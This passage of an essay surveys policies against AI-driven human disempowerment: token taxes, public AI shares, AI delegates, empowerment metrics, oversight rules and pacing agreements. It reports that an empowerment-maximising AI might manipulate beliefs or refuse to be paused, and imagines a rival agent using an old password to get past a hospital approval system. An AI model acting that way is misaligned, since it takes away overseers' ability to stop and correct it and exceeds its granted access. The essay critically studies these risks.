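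Uncertainty about consciousness makes the choice harder still. Suppose a machine civilisation would contain 1,000 times as much welfare as Merrow if the machines were conscious, and none if they weren't. If there were a 1% chance that they were conscious, its expected welfare would be ten times Merrow's. Someone who cared only about expected welfare would choose to replace the people, despite a 99% chance of ending up with no welfare at all. Many people would reject that gamble. In most circumstances they could keep the human population going while researchers tried to find out whether machines can be conscious, provided that people still had enough influence to insist on waiting.

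## Giving people income and ownership: AI taxes and capital shares

Governments could keep people comfortable without making them necessary again. They could tax AI and share out the money, or give everyone a stake in the companies that own the AI systems. Either policy would protect people's incomes more directly than their influence.

### A sales tax on AI

AI companies usually charge software developers by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose that governments add a percentage to that charge, like a sales tax. Only AI companies with revenue above a threshold would pay, and only on sales to final users. The tax would apply when a tenant asks a chatbot about her lease, but not when a property company uses one to draft leases.

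The tax would go to the country where the company bills the user. If an American model runs in an Irish data centre for a customer in Argentina, Argentina would get the money. This would help countries that have no AI companies of their own, and it would remove one reason to move data centres to tax havens.

To collect a tax on tokens, someone would have to count them, and AI companies would have a reason to under-report. Outsiders would struggle to check the count because the same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways and models often produce hidden reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud provider that runs the model keep its own logs and compare them with the company's figures. If that failed, the company would pay a standard amount based on average use for that type of model and language, an idea they take from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would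 examine how the model generated its answers. Only these audits would work for now, because the other two methods have unsolved technical problems.

The main purpose is to replace lost taxes on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, estimate that labour contributes about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue. Irwin and colleagues set out no plan for spending the money, but a bill that Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026 would fund jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and care for the elderly. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens and 3% of their AI revenue, and the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. Casar told DealBook that using two measures would stop companies from escaping the tax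 by redefining a token.

### How much would it raise?

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people who spend an average of $240 a year on AI, a 10% token tax would raise $240 million, or $24 a person. Businesses spend another $20 billion on AI, which the tax exempts. Wages total $200 billion, and the government collects a quarter of that in tax. If AI reduces wages by 10%, the government loses $5 billion, about 21 times what the token tax raises. Taxing business use as well would add $2 billion, but the two combined would still cover less than half the loss.

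These figures are invented, and household spending on AI could grow enormously. But much of the lost pay would become profit. If $15 billion of the $20 billion in lost wages became profit taxed at 20%, the government would recover $3 billion without any new tax. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, therefore recommend taxing income from capital more heavily instead of singling out AI.

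Forecasts for real governments vary widely. Iselin and Nunn (2026) project in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* that rapid AI growth could raise US federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* cites a worst case from the Windfall Trust in which developed countries lose 15% of their tax revenue because AI displaces workers. A country would be closer to the worst case if the profits from AI went abroad.

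The exemption for businesses is economically sound because it prevents the tax from building up along a supply chain. Without it, a flour mill, a bakery and a shop would each pay tax on their own AI and pass it on in their prices, so the price of a loaf of bread would include the tax three times. Korinek and Lockwood support the exemption for this reason. But it also means an employer who replaces 50 clerks with software pays no token tax on that software. Irwin and colleagues want taxes on automation to stop favouring machines over workers, but their own version would do little to achieve this. Casar's bill goes further and would tax a company that runs a freely available model itself to cut its workforce costs.

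### Avoidance, foreign pressure and slower adoption

Companies that run such models on their own chips would be hard to tax because no cloud provider would have logs. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would itself be a large undertaking. An alternative is to tax computing operations, which are easier to count. Irwin and colleagues object that a developer that halves the operations needed to write a web page would halve its tax, although the page replaces just as much human work. But their own token tax is a percentage of the bill, so it would also fall by half if competition made the developer pass the saving on to customers.

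Taxing tokens in the user's country leaves some cross-border problems unsolved. A multinational could still move its headquarters, and the United States has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues hope that a group as large as the European Union could resist such pressure. The Tax Foundation objects that taxing American data centres would drive investment overseas, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Irwin and colleagues have a better answer to this objection, which is that a token tax would apply to an American user wherever the data centre was.

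A tax also makes useful AI more expensive, so some people on tight budgets would stop using it. Gordon and Patel point out that the aims of slowing AI down and raising money conflict, because a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI raises little money. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that taxes on AI capital tend to hurt workers by lowering investment and wages. This is a stronger argument against taxing chips than against taxing chatbot subscriptions.

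Irwin and colleagues reply that the tax could begin only once AI was transforming the economy. But they also want governments to pass it early, before income from AI removes their incentive to look after citizens, as they believe oil has done in some countries. (They wrongly claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.) A government could do both by passing a law now that takes effect later, and Casar's link to unemployment works similarly. However, legislators can repeal a dormant tax before it has funded any payments, when few people would miss it.

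### Half of every large AI company

Taxing AI companies' sales doesn't change who owns them. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would give the public half of each large AI company. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in AI-related sales, including makers of advanced robots and AI chips. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to a public fund, leaving its existing owners with half. The fund would receive half of each class of share, so founders couldn't keep control through a special class with extra votes.

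A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint directors, who could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit without facing lawsuits for it. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for serious failings. Half the votes would usually be enough to block a decision but not to force one through.

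Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value on direct payments, health care, education or housing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who came up with the idea of collecting the tax in stock, estimate the public stake at $7 trillion in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. Five per cent of that is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American, which matches Sanders's estimate. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and many AI companies make no profit. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their value, each person's share would be about $200.

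Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, although President Trump and OpenAI both favour some form of public stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that a voluntary deal would probably give the public non-voting shares, or a contract that a later government could cancel.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned *universal capital accounts*, which would give people investments of their own. Another option is a *windfall clause*, a company's voluntary promise to share its gains if it makes a transformative breakthrough. For example, a company might promise a fifth of all annual profit above $500 billion. On a profit of $1 trillion, it would pay $100 billion, or about $12 for each person on Earth. Such a promise is easy to make now because it would cost nothing unless the company became enormously rich. By then, though, the company would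 have a strong incentive to escape the promise and plenty of money to fight it in court. Korinek and Lockwood see windfall clauses and public funds as a kind of insurance, since both pay out most if AI transforms the economy.

### Millidge and the landed aristocracy

Owning the machines may not be enough to stay in control of them. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) compares future human owners with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which was largely land. Within a century or two they had become minor players, even though they might have been expected to dominate the new economy because industry needed huge investments.

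Millidge thinks owners lose their position partly because the valuable kind of capital changes. A landlord knew what a field would yield but not what a cotton mill would earn there, so he charged a rent that left the mill owner with most of the gain. Buying a little of everything doesn't fully solve this, because much of the growth comes from new companies whose shares outsiders cannot yet buy. Owners also know less about a company than its managers do, and Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems. People might keep their shares long after losing control of the important decisions.

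England's history supports Millidge's argument more on power than on wealth, though he doesn't discuss England by name. Cheap American grain roughly halved wheat prices between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, which cut farm rents. In 1894 Parliament introduced a tax on large inheritances with a top rate of 8%, which it had raised to 40% by 1919. In 1911 the House of Lords lost the power to permanently block most laws. Yet *The Oligarchs Charter*, published by La Vie des idées, cites a 2019 analysis in which less than 1% of the English population still owned over half the land, and the aristocracy and gentry held about as much as companies, oligarchs and City bankers combined.

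Readers of Millidge's essay disagreed about such cases. One thought the comparison supported the opposite conclusion because the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich. Another replied that people notice the families who kept their estates and forget those who lost everything to revolution or land reform. The English aristocracy's losses were also partly political. Elected politicians imposed death duties and defeated the Lords, so owning capital protected the aristocracy less once many other people could vote.

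A further objection is that if people had equally capable AI that worked loyally for them, they would no longer know less than their managers, as if the aristocrats had owned a proportionate number of the industrialists. This would remove much of the problem Millidge describes, provided that the loyal systems were as competitive as the rest. His argument also requires machines that can own things. If machines are only property, the lost gains go to founders and managers, so humans still own the capital, even if most people have very little of it.

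### A smaller share of a larger total

Millidge describes the loss as a series of rounds. If newcomers take 1% of the value in each round, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. He thinks established owners probably keep less than half of the value in practice. If they lose 50% each round, their share drops below 1% after seven rounds.

This assumes that the newcomers take part of all wealth, including what people already have. Under secure property rights they would take only part of the new wealth, so people would grow richer even as their share of the total fell. Suppose people start with all the capital, worth 100 units, and total capital grows by 10% a year. Half of the growth on people's holdings goes to machine-run companies, which reinvest everything, so people's wealth grows by 5% a year.

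| Year | Total capital | People's capital | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 25 | 1,083 | 339 | 31% |
| 50 | 11,739 | 1,147 | 10% |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 13,150 | 1% |

After a century, people have about 130 times as much as they started with but own 1% of the total. If newcomers took only 1% of the growth, people's share would take about 760 years to halve. Millidge accepts that nearly everyone might live far better than today while humanity's share shrank towards zero. He compares this with the aristocrats' descendants, who have modern medicine and a house in the country.

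The table shows only the average, and someone who starts with nothing still has nothing after a 130-fold increase. The hopeful view of secure property therefore applies to most people only with something like universal shares or a public fund. The Sanders bill would also partly solve Millidge's problem about new companies, because the fund would automatically receive half of any AI company that grew past the threshold. However, it would not cover a shipping company that was run by AI systems but sold no AI.

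### Depending on the payer

Redistribution can restore people's incomes but leave them more dependent on the government. A worker who loses one job can look for another, and an employer who dismisses all its workers loses their output. If everyone lives on a government payment, they have no other payer to turn to, and the government loses no output by paying them less. The oil states show that such a government may still be generous, but it has fewer reasons to be.

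Taxing AI could even speed up this change by replacing revenue from workers with revenue from machines. A token tax on final users brings in money only while people can afford to buy AI, but that doesn't give the government a financial reason to support them. A 10% token tax would return at most about $9 of each $100 the government paid out, so it would still save money by not paying.

The government could also attach conditions to the payment. Ephram Nestor paid into the US pension system for 19 years before the government deported him for his past membership of the Communist Party and stopped his pension. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension and ruled that workers had no property right to their benefits. Congress still pays pensions to tens of millions of people, largely because pensioners vote. This is good evidence that a payment can last for generations without a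 legal guarantee. The evidence is weaker for a state that no longer needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, because only their votes would protect the payment.

### Making the payment hard to stop

A constitution can help if it protects the payment itself. Alaska's constitution stops politicians from spending the principal of the state's oil fund but doesn't guarantee the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that legislators had to approve the dividend like any other spending. The payment fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The Sanders bill wouldn't guarantee payments either, since Congress would decide each year how much to spend. Germany's constitution offers stronger protection. In 2019 the country's Constitutional Court struck down penalties that cut unemployment benefits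 by more than 30%, because the constitution's guarantee of human dignity includes a minimum standard of living.

Giving people their own shares would take the payment out of the annual budget. To take the money back, a government would have to tax or seize what people already owned, and they would notice. But people can also sell shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many who needed cash sold them cheaply. A ban on sales would prevent this, but Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, argues that property gives its owner political power only if she can invest it as she chooses. A share that she can neither sell nor move to another company would give her an income but little political power.

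Voting rights could restore some of that influence. But under the Sanders bill, the commission casts the votes, so people would again depend on politicians to choose good commissioners. If 340 million people voted their own shares instead, few would have time to study the companies, and managers would usually get their way. Citizens could elect the commissioners directly, or choose among competing funds to vote on their behalf.

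Having more than one source of income would also make people safer. If a payment has a 2% chance of ending each year, it has about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. With two smaller payments that each face the same risk independently, the chance that at least one lasts that long is about 60%. A public dividend and privately held shares might be close to independent if different institutions controlled them. They would offer little extra protection against a government that could ignore the courts, because it could stop both at once.

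## Keeping people's decisions effective: delegates, design goals and limits on automation

An income lets people choose their meals and holidays, but it gives them little say over the laws they live under or the companies around them. Several proposals are meant to protect that influence directly. Some would keep people necessary, either by building AI that works best alongside a person or by requiring a person's approval. Others are meant to give people influence even once they are no longer needed, through measures such as loyal AI representatives, AI designed to preserve human power, and agreements between competitors.

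### A negotiator for everyone

An *AI delegate* negotiates, complains or lobbies on one person's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with the competition that is pushing people out. A tenant with no time to study a 40-page lease could have her delegate negotiate it with the landlord's delegate. Drago and Laine (2025) add in *The Intelligence Curse* that such systems could show legislators what voters want in much more detail than opinion polls do.

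A delegate needs private information about its user, and an opponent can exploit anything the delegate reveals. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents on this with 1,764 paired scenarios and a scripted opponent. Because the opponent follows fixed rules, researchers can run the same negotiation with and without a disclosure and measure the loss it causes. For example, a woman selling a bicycle might accept $100, while the buyer would pay up to $200. If they split the difference, she gets $150. If her delegate reveals her minimum, the buyer's delegate can offer $101, which is $49 less.

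Besides being discreet, a delegate has to remember its user's preferences, keep its promises and revise plans with other agents while still acting for the person it represents, according to *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026). A delegate that checks with its user before every concession is easy to control but slow, while one that never checks may agree to something she would have refused. As machines get better at making deals with one another, people may also find those deals harder to oversee or interrupt.

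*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes another option, a single AI intermediary that serves both sides. A landlord might want a three-year commitment and his tenant a new boiler, but each may keep quiet for fear of looking eager. An intermediary that knew both wishes could suggest the trade, if it kept their secrets and did not profit from what they told it.

A delegate helps a person less when the other side has a better one. Suppose a flat is worth $1,200 a month to a tenant and the landlord would accept $800. Equally good delegates might settle on $1,000. If the landlord's delegate is better and captures 80% of the $400 gap, the rent is $1,120, and the tenant pays $1,440 more a year. She is still better off than without the flat, but she may face the same disadvantage with her employer, her insurer and the tax office. Duvenaud told Wiblin that governments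 are unlikely to let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise effective protest, and will keep the most capable models for themselves.

Cheap delegates could also help people act together. The delegates of 300 tenants in one building could form a bargaining group in seconds, while human organisers might need months. But delegates can only use the bargaining power tenants already have, and tenants have none if the landlord doesn't need them. If a data-centre operator offers him twice the rent for the whole building, even a perfect delegate can only find the tenants somewhere else to live.

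Drago and Laine hope that delegates could give the state a reason to care about people by earning them income it can tax. They imagine an economy in which each person owns an AI agent that relies on her taste and local knowledge and pays her what it earns. She would stay necessary for as long as customers paid more for her judgement than for a general-purpose model's. However, a plumber's agent that has learned how she diagnoses a faulty boiler may soon be able to do it without her. She would then be living on an asset she owned, with the same risks as any other small shareholder.

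### Counting the choices that matter

AI could also have the preservation of human power as its own goal, which requires a way to measure that power. The usual starting point is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005 as the largest amount of information a person's actions can carry about later outcomes:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*) = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)].

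Here *A* is what she does, *S* is what happens later, and *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty about *S* that remains once *A* is known. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, so the measure reflects what she could do, whether or not she does it.

If her actions always have the same effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes she can bring about and tell apart. Four such outcomes give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If every choice leads to the same comfortable life, she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Empowerment is lower when her choices are unreliable. If she has two buttons and each does what the other should do 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

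The score also depends on which outcomes the measure includes. In Merrow, the imagined country whose rich citizens cannot change its laws, people would score zero on legislation but quite well on everyday choices such as what to have for dinner.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. They trained it to stop where the code became hard for a language model to predict, so it writes the routine parts and leaves the programmer to make the decisions that shape the program. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using it more than an ordinary assistant whose suggestions had a length limit. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the ordinary assistant, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%.

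This is encouraging, but the study was small and used short programming problems. The method also treats a predictable choice as one that the person doesn't need to make. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could automatically take actions a person would predictably have taken. If an assistant voted for someone who had supported the same party for 40 years, it would usually vote as she would have and save her a trip to the polling station, but she would lose the chance to change her mind.

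### When more influence is worth less

A high empowerment score can come from control over things that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can give her a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, so she has 8³ = 512 possible histories. Or the robot can let her reach whichever goal she wants. She then has only 13 possible histories, because she can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none.

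| What the person can change | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, however comfortable she is | 1 | 0 bits |
| Which of four outcomes occurs | 4 | 2 bits |
| Which of her four goals she reaches, and when | 13 | 3.7 bits |
| Seven switches that affect none of her goals | 512 | 9 bits |

A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches. A government could similarly let citizens customise every detail of its website while ignoring their views on taxes.

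Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a statistic for systems already in use. It compares how often people achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. If residents who campaign for a bus route get it 90% of the time, but any proposed route has a 90% chance of opening anyway, the campaigns make no difference. The statistic could be useful in the agency audits that RAND's researchers are developing, because it separates influence from luck. Its results would depend on accurate records of what people wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend it for measurement, not for training AI.

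*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) counts goals instead of outcomes. For each goal a person might have, the AI system estimates the probability that she would reach it if she tried, discounted for delay. In a simple version of the formula, it squares these probabilities and adds them up to get *n*, the effective number of goals within her reach. Someone certain of reaching any of four goals has *n* = 4, while someone with a 50% chance at each has *n* = 4 × 0.5² = 1, because squaring favours reliable options.

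The system then tries to keep the sum of 1/*n* across the population low. If two people each have four goals within reach, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If one has 16 and the other has one, it is 1/16 + 1, or about 1.06, which is worse. Giving the first person a billion options would still leave the sum above 1, so no amount of power for one person can make up for leaving another with a single option. The system needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue them, but it doesn't have to infer what anyone wants.

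The formula treats all goals on that list alike, which creates a problem for political influence. Suppose the list contains 100 flavours of ice cream and one goal of replacing the government. A system that made elections meaningless and invented two new flavours would raise *n* from 101 to 102. A better list might prevent this, but somebody would have to decide how many of its entries should concern democracy.

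Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to make an AI system follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. In their earlier *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which included a small simulated experiment, they also noted that the system might, as a side effect, manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused if doing so increased total human power. They were unsure whether this would be undesirable, because it would happen only when it increased human power by their measure. That reasoning is weak if the measure is wrong, which is when people would most need to pause the system. They called for tests in large, safety-critical settings with real people.

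AI that preserves people's power could also serve its buyer less well. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested helpers in small simulated rooms that a user shared with a bystander. When a helper could move boxes from a distance and freeze the bystander for three steps, one that worked towards the user's apparent goals reduced the bystander's control in 96 of 100 layouts. A helper that maximised the user's empowerment reduced it in 27, because it was built to assume that the bystander moved at random and so had less reason to freeze them. Giving both people equal weight left the user worse off. A company that buys AI to raise profits has no reason to accept such a loss for strangers, so the law would probably have to require it.

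### Rules that keep a person in charge

The law could also reserve some decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues discuss mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI may own. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning any assets or shares, sitting on a company's board or serving as a senior executive. They admit this sounds silly now, but they want the principle in place before companies are tempted to hand over those roles.

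Such rules make people legally necessary even when machines could do the work alone. How much a rule protects people depends on what it requires. Suppose a bank's software makes 9,600 loan decisions a day, and the law says a person must review each one. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can handle 96 in an eight-hour day, so the bank needs 100 reviewers. At five seconds per case, it needs only two. The bank complies either way, but in the second case the reviewers are hardly deciding anything. A minimum review time would help, though it would also make the rule much more expensive.

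Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade them grows with their cost. Countries that keep them may also fall behind those that don't, and people could end up with the least influence in the most powerful economies. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight repeatedly but find that competition leaves them no effective way to provide it.

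Some rules that require people to do a job have lasted for decades. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks since 1949, officially for safety, so station attendants still do it for them. The rule costs drivers little, and petrol stations can't move to another state without losing their customers. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a limit that puts neither country at much of a disadvantage. Similar rules for company management or military planning look less likely to last, because speed is valuable there and the work can move abroad.

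A company can also build limits into its models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that a model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. The draft fits an earlier plan by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, for a "humanist" superintelligence that remains subordinate to people, which Digital Watch describes in *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*.

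If a hospital's approval system went down on a Friday night, a Microsoft agent following the draft code would have to wait for someone to approve an order for medicines, while a rival's agent might use an old password to place it. Waiting is right for a machine that might be mistaken, but some customers will prefer the agent that completes the task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

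The code would forbid the refusals to pause that Heitzig and Potham consider possible, but it protects the control of whoever is in charge of the model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). In an office, that person works for the employer. Neither a clerk replaced by the model nor a customer whose application it rejects has that authority.

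### Agreements to slow down

Rules and design codes work less well when competitors ignore them, which is why Critch wanted more research on bargaining between companies and between states. Suppose two countries each rate outcomes out of 10. Both give 8 to a world where both limit automation and 5 to one where neither does. If only one drops its limits, it rates the result 10 and the other rates it 2. Each country does better by dropping its limits, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both end up at 5.

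An agreement has to take away the 2 points a country would gain by cheating. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the penalty has to exceed 8 points, which may be more than either country could credibly threaten. If they catch 80%, a penalty of just over 2.5 points is enough. Better verification therefore makes agreements possible between rivals who cannot punish each other severely. Drago and Laine suggest AI auditors that could examine a rival's confidential records and reveal only whether it had complied. Both sides would first have to agree that nobody had tampered with the auditors.

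Clever negotiators can still fail to agree. Two AI diplomats might each try to gain an advantage by irrevocably committing to accept no less than 60% of the benefits, which would make a deal impossible.

In 2026 people inside the AI industry began to ask for agreements of this kind. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block dangerous training. A laboratory might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

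If laboratories produced such a model every six months, a 75-day wait after each one would extend the time needed for ten generations from five years to about seven. Two extra years could matter a great deal to a legislature that needs three years to pass a law, but they would only delay the loss of people's bargaining power. The tests are also designed to detect dangerous models, so a safe model could pass them and still replace an accounts department.

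A pacing law needs a reliable way to identify the models it covers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A pacing law with the same threshold would not cover them, so regulators would have to measure what models can do.

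Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Large laboratories can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. A rule that applied only to the strongest models would reduce this problem, since few small companies can build them.

### Safety technology, useful tools and stronger democracy

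Drago and Laine worry instead that frightened governments would take control of AI and never give it back. Their programme to break the intelligence curse therefore starts with technology that makes AI less dangerous no matter who uses it. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor wastewater for new diseases and use AI to rewrite insecure software. If these defences worked, governments would have less reason to restrict AI to a few laboratories, and it could spread more widely.

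The next part of the programme is meant to keep people necessary. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make workers more productive rather than agents that replace them. They would also make it easier for small businesses to adapt models to their own knowledge and keep control of their data. A baker who knows why her bread fails in wet weather could then sell that knowledge through her own model instead of giving it away to a large AI lab.

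They concede that this cannot last for ever, but argue that even a few extra years would let more people build skills and assets and give democracies time to respond. In April 2025 they estimated from the trend at the time that AI would take almost seven more years to reach 80% reliability on month-long software tasks. By September 2026, the benchmark forecast that Naam criticised had already reached 26.7 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, less than three doublings away, so the trend now points to a much earlier date. Naam found that AI does far worse in real work than on benchmarks, which gives more hope that people will stay useful for longer.

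Developers also have little reason to build only tools if agents sell better. Tools may also help the most talented people most. Drago and Laine argue that states would still invest in people if only a small fraction remained economically useful, because states would want to find and train that fraction. But a state that needed one child in 1,000 could test everyone at age ten and then neglect the rest.

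The programme's last part would strengthen democracy, so that people have influence even after their work has lost its value. It includes campaign-finance reform, tougher anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. Speed matters because a president with AI advisers could issue orders in an afternoon that would take a court two years to review. Drago and Laine would also use AI to track lobbying and collect citizens' views in detail. These reforms are worth having even if AI progress stalls. But the institutions they are meant to fix have to pass them, and must do so while officials still depend on voters enough to want them.

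### Fixing one system without weakening another

A measure that restores people's influence in one area can reduce it elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that regulates AI-made culture to protect the public, and in doing so gains power over what citizens hear, including about the government. Giving voters more direct control could make the state more dependent on the public, but would also leave the state more exposed to whatever ideas machines were spreading.

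They therefore call for research on *ecosystem alignment*, the problem of how a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems can keep serving people even when each machine already does what its operator asked. A delegate, for example, could serve its user perfectly and still depend on a company for computing power, a court to enforce its contracts and a legislature to keep it legal. If those three stopped being accountable to people, the delegate would be able to do very little for its user.

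Research on this has barely begun. Kulveit and colleagues suggest borrowing from ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems, but say they have no compelling picture of a society where highly capable AI is everywhere and people still have meaningful influence.
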